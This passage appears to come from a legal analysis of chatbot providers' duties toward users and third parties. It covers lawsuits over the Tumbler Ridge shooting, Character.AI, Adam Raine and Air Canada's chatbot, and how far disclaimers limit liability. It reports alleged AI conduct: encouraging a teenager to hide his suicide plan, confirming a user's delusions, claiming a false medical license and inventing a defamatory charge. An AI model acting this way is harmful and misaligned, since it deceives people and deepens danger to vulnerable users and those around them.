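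Thirty more plaintiffs later sued OpenAI, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in California on September 21. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that this suit too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police. Weichel's (2026) *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* reports that Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general at the time, said the company had refused to share the chat history with the government.

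The dispute inside OpenAI, as the families describe it, closely resembles the one at the Berkeley hospital. Moore thought Poddar was dangerous, and his superior stopped the attempt to confine him. The California Supreme Court let Tarasoff's parents sue both men, and the university that employed them, for failing to protect her. If a court found that OpenAI owed the victims a duty, the leaders' disagreement with their safety team would not by itself excuse the company.

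Poddar's threat pointed to one woman, but it is not clear that the conversations OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 identified the school or anyone in it. If the conversations described violence without a target, OpenAI could rely on *Thompson*. The families allege a specific threat to "real people," which would answer that argument, but they will need the conversations to support the allegation.

The other difference is timing. Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months after he told Moore of his plan. A police visit to Van Rootselaar in June 2025 would have had to have effects that lasted until the following February. The families could reply that her second account gave OpenAI another chance to recognize her. They allege that she continued the same conversations there and that the company again did nothing.

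### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first argued that the cases were in the wrong country. In dozens of motions filed by mid-September, it asked the court to dismiss them so that the plaintiffs could sue in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. It also argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, firearms rules and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province weakened the argument about its own interests by suing in California three days later. If the court grants the motions anyway, *Tarasoff* and *Brown* will matter much less, because neither binds a Canadian court.

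OpenAI also argues that no law required it to tell the police about the shooter's conversations, according to court papers unsealed in early December and described by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient clearly threatens a specific person. It also argues more generally that it should not be legally responsible for what its users do.

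OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. The plaintiffs claim that an update in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent material. OpenAI responds that, after a series of safety-related replies, she complained about the new version and said she would switch to other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

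An assistant that suggests professional help 500 times has largely met the small duty that Justice Kaufman proposed in *Nally*, to advise a troubled person to get medical care. But that duty protects the user. Advice that she ignored did not help the people at the school, and a therapist whose patient threatened to kill someone could not satisfy *Tarasoff* by recommending another therapist.

The refusals could even help the families. Each one suggests that the system detected something wrong with a request, so 1,800 of them make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the danger was hidden, although an automatic refusal does not prove that any employee knew about it. The total also leaves out how often ChatGPT complied, and *Mother Jones*, citing unnamed sources, has reported conversations in which the chatbot gave her praise and practical help.

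Any such help would mean the families did not need to show a special relationship, because a company that contributed to the danger cannot rely on the rule that protects bystanders. They would still have to prove that the replies increased the risk and helped cause the deaths. Their claims about the product and about aiding and abetting rely on this argument, and could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to call the police.

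No ruling on the motions to dismiss had been reported by early December. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret and allowed only narrow redactions. According to the Canadian Press, she described a central issue in the cases as ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". That description may help the families argue that the assistant had something like a counselor's role, but Corley was ruling on public access to the logs and did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty.

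She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting disclosure of electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. A provider would therefore struggle to use her decision to argue that privacy law prevents it from warning anyone. Even where the Act applies, it permits a provider to tell the authorities about a life-threatening emergency.

### A duty that comes from the role

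OpenAI's denial that it is like a psychotherapist answers only the version of the families' case that extends *Tarasoff* from therapists to assistants that do a therapist's work. Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, told The New York Times that a therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has to warn that person. He wondered whether the same might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". The Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes him.

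Calo's condition fits the functional-role standard and would cover Ruth, while a claimed-role standard would leave her husband unprotected.

The same page reports Altman's suggestion that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as talks with a therapist. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's position in court. California's privilege for therapy has an exception for dangerous patients, and Tobriner relied on that exception when he created the duty. A company that asks for a therapist's privilege should expect courts to consider a therapist's obligations too.

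If courts based the duty on the assistant's role and copied *Tarasoff* as it stood in 1976, a provider would be liable for dangers that a competent therapist should have recognized, even if no employee had read the conversation. The provider could not avoid liability by turning off its filters, but it would again have a reason to keep the assistant from discussing distress at all.

The counselor role is also a poor way to identify dangerous users. Someone planning an attack may use the assistant as a search engine and never mention their feelings. A duty based on a counseling relationship would not apply to that person, however alarming their questions. Yet it would cover very large numbers of people like Ruth, most of whom will never hurt anyone.

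### A duty that comes from knowledge

The alternative would make the provider responsible for what it has learned, whether the user had come for comfort, for help with a budget or for information about a target. The families' most serious allegation, that trained reviewers identified a credible threat and the company did not report it, fits this duty much better than an analogy to therapy. The duty would also satisfy Mosk, who was willing to hold therapists liable only if they had in fact predicted violence.

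Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes another suit that depends on what the company knew. A woman suing as Jane Doe says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user, and that the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Edelson PC, which represents her, says OpenAI's safety system had already flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" before a human reviewer restored his account.

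If these allegations are true, OpenAI had a human review, an identified victim and a direct request for help. Doe was herself warning the company about the danger, so a warning to her would have been useless. The useful step was to close the account, which is one reason to describe the duty as protecting people and not only warning them.

California law currently offers little support for a duty to warn. The campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about the threat but had no duty to warn, and the majority in *Nally* held that knowing of a danger does not create a duty to prevent it. Under *Brown*, a plaintiff needs a special relationship or some other recognized ground for a duty before foreseeability matters.

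The families could argue that a provider has a special relationship with its users because it can control how they use the product. OpenAI used that control when it banned the shooter's account. But being able to close an account gives a provider much less control than a parent has over a child, and the shooter soon returned to the service.

They might instead argue that OpenAI undertook to protect the public when it set up a team to review threats and a threshold for reporting them. But they would struggle to show that the people at the school relied on the team, because those people had probably never heard of it. The review also did not increase the danger to them. A court would therefore have to extend the existing rules to impose a duty based on knowledge, and a legislature could do so more cleanly.

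### The Florida State University suits

The lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University show what this duty would not cover. Askins and Mall each sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in Tallahassee, in separate filings titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

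OpenAI could not easily make the first argument about Tumbler Ridge, because it had reviewed and banned the account. If OpenAI is right about the facts in Florida, a duty based on actual knowledge would not apply there. A duty based on a counselor's role might apply, but only if the gunman had used ChatGPT as something like a counselor and a competent counselor would have recognized the danger. The claim that ChatGPT encouraged him does not depend on either duty.

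The comparison also exposes a bad incentive, because the company's legal position is better in the case where it says it knew nothing. Lior sees this danger but expects courts to reject willful blindness, since the companies already know that some users become violent. As in the test with five signs, knowledge should include what a reasonable review of the provider's own flags would have shown. That would bring back some of the "should have" standard Mosk disliked, but courts would consider only whether the company looked at its flags, not whether it could foresee violence.

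### Would a narrow duty protect privacy?

Lior thinks a duty to protect may in one respect suit AI companies better than therapists. A therapist who warns others breaks a strict promise of confidentiality, while users of general-purpose assistants have much weaker privacy rights. Critics of technology companies usually complain about this weakness, but it would make a life-saving disclosure easier to justify.

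This argument is stronger on the provider's legal obligations than on the user's behavior. Clark objected that people stop confiding when they fear exposure. That fear depends on what they believe about their privacy, not on what the law guarantees. Ruth may assume her conversations are private even though her provider never promised that. If so, a report to the police could deter her and others from seeking help just as much as a therapist's warning would.

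Lior acknowledges that reviewers at a technology company may be less skilled than therapists at predicting violence, and that violent talk is common online, so many reports would be false alarms. Often the company would have no identifiable person to warn. If a broad duty did lead companies to watch everyone, governments might also collect what the companies found, perhaps in violation of the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

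She therefore proposes starting with conversations that automated systems have already flagged as potentially dangerous and keeping all others inaccessible to the company. She regards the Tumbler Ridge case as relatively straightforward because the system flagged the account and people then reviewed it. Under this narrow rule, Ruth's husband would have some protection if a filter flagged her threat and a reviewer judged it serious, but none if the filter classified her message as ordinary marital anger.

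## What have the lawsuits over users' deaths settled about duty?

The lawsuits have resolved very little about duty. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death. In the leading decision, from May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit to continue. The parties settled before any appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The ruling still matters for Ruth because the judge found a duty without deciding whether a chatbot can be a counselor.

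### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he talked to several characters, including one described as a "licensed CBT" (cognitive behavioral therapy) therapist, but mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He fell in love with one of them, withdrew to his bedroom and quit his basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the character asked him to come home to her.

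Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, the founders' former employer. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the others continue, including those for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She also dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the suit at Garcia's request.

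### A duty that comes from releasing the app

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. In Florida, a defendant can take on a duty to prevent someone's suicide by taking custody and control of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son, but argued that its control over the app was enough. Conway noted that she had cited no authority for this.

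Conway instead based the duty on a 1992 decision of the Florida Supreme Court, under which a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A later case adds that the defendant must be in a position to control that risk. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, in part because Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway concluded that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and that they therefore had to reduce it or ensure sufficient precautions to protect others from it.

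This is the ordinary duty not to endanger people, applied to the launch of a product. It applies whether the character played a therapist or a queen, and whatever the terms of service called it, so the reasoning needs neither the functional-role nor the claimed-role standard. Ruth's family could easily apply it to the transcript in which the assistant agreed that they would be better off without her. For the transcript in which the assistant was kind, they would have to show that the assistant itself created a danger, perhaps because its design encouraged a despairing woman to confide only in software.

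That second argument would be harder in California, where foreseeability alone would not be enough under *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*.

Conway's discussion of duty is less than three pages long and binds no other judge. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman thought that early victories for plaintiffs like this one might offer "false hope" about how such suits will end, though he also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

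### What the therapist characters added

The characters' claimed roles mattered to only one of Garcia's claims, the one for deceptive trade practices. She alleged that the service often recommended characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", and Conway accepted this as an adequate allegation of deception. But a Florida plaintiff must also show that the deception caused harm, and Garcia did not specifically allege that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because she alleged that he believed the characters were real people.

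A standard based on the role an assistant claims would have the same problem. A false credential harms only people who believe it, but a teenager may depend on a "therapist" he knows has no license.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Courts developed the rule in cases about objects such as cars and water heaters. They have usually refused to apply it to ideas and words, and have rejected suits that blamed video games and Dungeons & Dragons materials for people's deaths.

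Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app's design, but not where they arose from the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages, giving them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programming characters with human mannerisms such as saying "Uhm". A Florida judge had drawn a similar distinction in a case about the ride service Lyft, whose app had allegedly distracted a driver.

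This line between design and expression is hard to maintain, since "Uhm" is both a design choice and something a character says. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. If that is enough, lawyers can trace nearly any sentence from a chatbot back to its design. Under a stricter judge, Ruth's kind transcript might oddly be the better one for a product claim, because the lack of any check for suicidal thinking is a missing safety feature, while the sentence agreeing with her despair looks more like expression.

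Product law also applies to companies that never dealt with the user. Google remained a defendant partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product, the underlying model. A claim of careless counseling would not obviously apply to such a company.

### Why the judge would not yet call the output speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the characters' output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and its conversations to those on social media, both of which the Constitution protects, but had not explained how words strung together by a language model resemble either one. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Barrett, who asked whether a human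 being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the choice to AI.

The free-speech organization FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls this analysis "cursory". The criticism has some merit. If the rights belong to users, it is not obvious why it should matter whether a person chose the words, because a reader can take an idea from a text either way. Conway also wrote ten months before the Supreme Court treated talk therapy as speech in *Chiles v. Salazar*. She left the question open, and another provider can raise it again with a stronger precedent.

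### The settlements and the bankruptcy

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Settling a case does not establish whether a company owed a duty, so Conway's ruling remains an early decision on untested allegations.

The company's bankruptcy that October showed another limit of these suits. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, well over twice the opening bid for the company's assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed the bankruptcy on its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users the service would close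 if no suitable buyer appeared.

Any family with an unpaid claim would have to share what is left with the other creditors. A duty of care compensates people only if the provider or its insurer can pay, which is one reason the claims against Google mattered so much.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, so his parents' case is closer to Ruth's. According to their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, he began using it regularly for his high school work in September 2024. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety, the deaths of his dog and his grandmother, and his feeling that life was meaningless. His parents allege that ChatGPT moved "into the role of confidant and therapist". By April 2025, he was allegedly having more than 300 chats a day with it.

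The parents allege in part that ChatGPT failed to protect him. When he first described feeling no happiness, it allegedly did not suggest a mental health professional, and it allegedly kept talking later, after he had shown it evidence of suicide attempts. They also allege that it increased the danger. They say it discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden.

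None of the Raines' seven claims is for malpractice. Two allege strict product liability, one for defective design and one for failure to warn, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The other three are for wrongful death, for the losses Adam himself suffered, and for violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the Raines argue that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license. Describing ChatGPT as a therapist helps explain how Adam came to depend on it, but a court does not have to accept that description to uphold the four main claims.

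Much of the plaintiffs' evidence of bad design consists of OpenAI's own instructions to the model. The complaint alleges that early versions of the model refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told the model to give users who raised the subject "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content.

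California juries can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. OpenAI has a reasonable argument on the second test, since a flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. That argument does not apply to the alleged advice to keep the plan hidden, which has no obvious benefit.

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is correct, it largely rebuts any complaint that ChatGPT never referred him to anyone, and it makes causation harder to prove, because he might have ignored further referrals too.

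The hundred referrals that OpenAI mentions are a much weaker answer to the claim that ChatGPT also made things worse. A doctor who recommends a specialist a hundred times and also gives dangerous advice is still responsible for the advice. By the family's figures, Adam had about three times that many chats on a single day in April. A counselor whose client ignored the same suggestion a hundred times would also be expected to try something else.

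### Thirty-three cases and an argument about services

No verdict or ruling on duty in the Raines' case had been reported by early December 2026. Other families' suits are now in a joint proceeding in San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a judge coordinated twelve cases in February. The court calls them the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which reflects the plaintiffs' lawyers' choice to argue product liability. By December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

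One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* quotes his father, who believes ChatGPT persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor, introduced existential ideas Mathias had not asked about, and romanticized the deaths of ancient thinkers. When he asked whether he should kill himself, it allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

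A duty limited to counselors might not cover Mathias until that last question, because discussing the Stoics is not counseling. A product claim avoids this gap because it concerns what the system did to him, whether or not that counts as counseling.

The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI has argued in court that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims fail, because they apply only to products, and the families would have to prove carelessness. But calling ChatGPT a service could also expose OpenAI to Section 299A of the Restatement, which sets how much skill people owe when they provide services in a profession or trade. The court could then ask what service OpenAI was providing when Ruth wrote about her despair at eleven at night. OpenAI would presumably reply that it was providing information, and a judge would have to read the conversations to decide.

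### One conversation and two deaths

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI, his in federal court and hers in a California state court. They allege that over hundreds of hours, ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that his mother and others were plotting against him.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because the state case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, but he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about, and that the risk that a user will hurt himself may differ from the risk that he will hurt his mother. Evidence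 that a provider knew its assistant could deepen users' despair would therefore help Ruth's family more than it would help her husband, if she had threatened him.

The mother's estate may not need the duty that *Tarasoff* placed on therapists, because strict product liability can protect bystanders as well as users. Conway cited a Florida decision that extended it to foreseeable bystanders, and California has a similar rule. If ChatGPT was defective and the defect led to the killing, Adams's estate could recover damages even though she had no relationship with OpenAI and nobody there knew she was in danger. Her estate would still have to prove that the chatbot, and not her son's illness alone, caused her death.

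### Eight states sue over promises of safety

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

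These suits rely on consumer protection laws, so the states do not have to show that OpenAI owed any particular user a duty of care. Like the claimed-role standard, they depend on what the company claimed, but the relevant claim is that the product is safe, not that it is a counselor. This usefully extends the standard, because a provider that never mentions therapy may still promise safety, and Ruth might rely on that promise just as much.

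Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Those measures address the charges about children better than the charge that OpenAI misled adults. A finding that OpenAI deceived consumers would not establish how carefully its assistant must respond to a user in despair.

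### How far ordinary law reaches

Product liability and ordinary negligence can apply to a provider even if no court decides whether its assistant was a counselor. The strength of either claim by Ruth's family would depend on the transcript, and the family would also have to prove that the defect or negligence caused her harm.

| Ground | The assistant agrees that her family would be better off without her | The assistant is kind but never asks about suicide or mentions a doctor |
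|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Available if the court traces the reply to a design choice | Available if the missing safety check counts as a defect |
| Failure to warn | Weak unless a warning would have changed what she did | Weak for the same reason |
| Ordinary negligence | Strong, because the reply increased the danger | Weak unless the conversations left her worse off |
| Counselor's duty | Available, but adds little | Strong if a court recognizes the duty |

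A failure-to-warn claim is weaker for Ruth than it was for Garcia, who alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks. Ruth is an adult, so no parent decides which apps she uses.

### What a counselor's duty would add

The largest addition would be a duty to find out whether the user is in danger. A competent counselor would ask about suicide if Ruth said she saw no point in going on, so failing to ask would be a breach. Under product law, her lawyers would have to show that a reasonable design includes that question, and a provider such as OpenAI could argue about costs and false alarms across all its users.

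A counselor must also act on the answer, perhaps by urging her to see a doctor, raising the subject again the next night or, in an emergency, involving someone else. Ordinary negligence law rarely requires any of this from a defendant that did not create the danger.

A counselor's duty would also change what the court examines. A design claim concerns a product that millions of people use, and a design can be reasonable overall yet serve one person badly. Under a counselor's duty, the court would consider the particular user and what she had already revealed, so sixty nights of messages would affect what the assistant owed her on the sixty-first. Clinicians would testify about the proper response, whereas a product case might rely mainly on testimony from engineers.

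A counselor's duty could also help plaintiffs prove causation. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and a death, unless the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. A provider that owed Ruth a counselor's duty could not so easily argue that her own decision ended its responsibility, because the duty would have been meant to prevent her suicide.

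The duty would not make a provider liable for every death that followed a conversation. Human counselors lose clients to suicide without being negligent, and Ruth's family would still have to show that a better response would probably have saved her. In California, they would also have to persuade a court that their case differs from *Nally*, which refused to impose a duty to refer on unlicensed counselors. The Raines and the families in the coordinated cases can avoid that argument, because a claim that ChatGPT was defective or made a user's danger worse does not depend on what *Nally* requires of counselors.

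## How much responsibility can a disclaimer remove?

A provider that faces any of these claims will point to what it told the user. Ruth's provider states in its terms of service that the assistant is no substitute for professional care, and it may also show a line under the chat box saying that the assistant can make mistakes. Such notices can have four legal effects. They can deny that the assistant has a role, such as counselor. They can warn the user of a danger. They can make it unreasonable for the user to rely on an answer, which defeats claims that depend on reliance. If they are part of a contract, they can waive the user's right to sue. Courts test each effect differently, so a notice that protects a company from one claim may not protect it from another.

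### Denying the role

The closest precedent concerns Quicken Family Lawyer, a Parsons Technology program that provided legal forms, including wills, and instructions for completing them. A Texas committee that enforced the state's ban on practicing law without a license sued the company. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the program advised users to consult an attorney only when they first started it, and the packaging carried no such notice.

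In January 1999, federal trial judge Barefoot Sanders ruled that selling Parsons Technology's legal software was itself the practice of law, and he banned it in Texas. The Dallas branch of the state's Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee was also investigating Nolo Press, a publisher of self-help legal software, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 1507*, an analysis for Texas legislators. Within months, the legislature exempted software from the definition of practicing law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The Fifth Circuit then lifted the ban because of the new law, without deciding whether Sanders had been right (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*, 1999).

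Ruth's provider uses almost the same words, but in Texas those words protected the company only because the legislature had given them that effect. Sanders had judged the program by what it did and ruled against it despite the notice at first start-up. Without a statute like Texas's, a provider can't assume that denying the role settles a licensing case. Even the Texas exemption requires a conspicuous notice, and the page of terms Ruth clicked past probably doesn't qualify. The exemption also covers only whether a company may sell the product, so it doesn't protect the company if a customer sues over a badly drafted will that turns out to be worthless.

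In a negligence suit, a provider could make better use of section 299A, under which people who make their lower skill clear owe only the skill they claim. If a man says he is no electrician and then rewires his neighbor's kitchen, a court may expect less skill of him, but he still owes ordinary care. His disclaimer also protects him less the more often he returns to do more wiring. The same reasoning applies to Ruth's assistant, which has counseled her sixty times.

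### Warning of a danger

ChatGPT's warnings helped OpenAI win an early American defamation case about a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a charge of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the case (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost without a trial in May 2025.

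Judge Tracie Cason gave three independent reasons. The first, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for fact. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Besides the warnings, she could also consider that Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). He established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

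The decision is a weak precedent for counseling, partly because Cason asked what the words meant to one particular reader, Riehl. In Ruth's case the reader would be an isolated woman in despair at eleven at night, and the answer would be unfavorable to the provider. Riehl could also compare the summary with the complaint, but Ruth would have no such document to check if the assistant agreed with her that her family would be better off without her.

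The warning also has to match the danger. A warning about factual mistakes, such as a wrong date or an invented court case, does not tell a user that months of sympathetic conversation might deepen her despair or replace the people she would otherwise have called. A more specific warning would help the provider against a claim for failure to warn. It would help much less against a claim of defective design, because American product law generally does not let a maker substitute a warning for removing a hazard when removal is reasonable. And if Ruth threatened her husband, a disclaimer shown to her would not protect him.

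### Making reliance unreasonable

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied on time, and learned that the airline did not give these discounts after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

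In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and are harmed by. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

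He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have found the right answer through the link. The airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

Both parts of this reasoning would help Ruth's case. Her provider could not treat the assistant as a third party responsible for its own bad advice, and a sentence in the terms would not automatically override what the assistant told her every evening. But Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms and never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have worked. The decision also binds no other court, and the award was less than the price of the tickets.

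Another difference is that an airline is the authority on its own refund policy, so a customer has good reason to believe its chatbot about refunds. An AI company has no such authority on Ruth's marriage or her state of mind. If the company told her during the conversation that the assistant's suggestions might not suit someone in her condition, a court could well find that she should have been more careful with a specific piece of advice.

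That finding would not end her case, because misrepresentation requires reliance on a statement, but not every negligence claim does. Her complaint is that the assistant increased the danger she was in when it agreed, in the transcript, that her family would be better off without her. She would not have to prove that she thought the reply came from an expert.

### "The characters are fictional"

Character Technologies makes the boldest version of the reliance argument in its response to Pennsylvania's lawsuit over the chatbot that claimed to have a medical license. According to the law firm Dechert's summary, the company argues that a user who knows from the disclaimers that an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

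This argument is right for many users. A novelist who writes scenes with a fictional therapist has no complaint if the therapist's diagnosis is nonsense. But the argument is a poor answer to Pennsylvania, because the state accuses the company of unlawful practice and does not have to show that anyone relied on the character. The argument also assumes that the whole conversation stays inside the story. If a user asks about a character's license and the character gives a license number, the user has a general notice that the character is invented and a specific answer that the credential is real. A company that wants to rely on the notice should stop its characters from contradicting it.

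Fiction can affect people who know it is fiction. People cry at films, and a teenager can become attached to a character he knows is software. If his family claims that the design made him dependent, what he believed about the character is relevant to the claim but does not refute it.

Ruth's provider could hardly use this defense, because her assistant plays no character and she asks it about her actual husband. The company also depends on people relying on its answers, since few would pay for answers they were supposed to ignore. It can reasonably ask users to double-check important facts, but asking them not to rely on the service at all would contradict most of its marketing.

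### Waiving the right to sue

A waiver is much stronger than the other three, because it denies the user a remedy even if the company was careless. The sentence in the terms about professional care is not a waiver. But companies often add separate clauses that limit their liability, and Ruth accepted any that were in the terms with the same click.

*Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), decided by the California Supreme Court, is the leading case on when such clauses fail. Hugo Tunkl entered the university's hospital in Los Angeles in June 1956 and signed admission papers that released it from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. He was in great pain, sedated and probably unable to read. He later sued over his treatment by two of the hospital's doctors, and his widow continued the suit after he died. A jury decided that he knew, or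 should have known, what he was signing, so the only question left was whether the release was enforceable.

Justice Tobriner, who wrote the *Tarasoff* opinion thirteen years later, held for a unanimous court that it would not. A California statute, section 1668 of the Civil Code, forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury or violation of law. Courts had disagreed about whether it also covered ordinary carelessness, but they had consistently refused to enforce releases that affect "the public interest". Tobriner drew six signs of such a contract from the earlier cases, and held that a contract need only show some of them. Tunkl's showed all six. Ruth's contract would fare like this:

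- The business is of a kind generally thought suitable for public regulation. Several states now regulate AI systems that offer mental health support, so this probably fits.
- The service is of great public importance and a practical necessity for some people. The provider would dispute this. Nobody needs an assistant for a household budget, though Ruth has nobody else to talk to.
- The company offers the service to any member of the public who qualifies. General-purpose assistants clearly do.
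- The company has a decisive advantage in bargaining. Ruth could not negotiate the terms. She could have chosen another assistant or none, which was not true of a man in pain in a hospital admission room.
- The contract is a standard form, with no option to pay more for protection against negligence. This fits too, unless the provider sells such an option.
- The customer comes under the company's control and is exposed to its carelessness. This fits worst. The hospital had charge of Tunkl's body, and Ruth can close the window.

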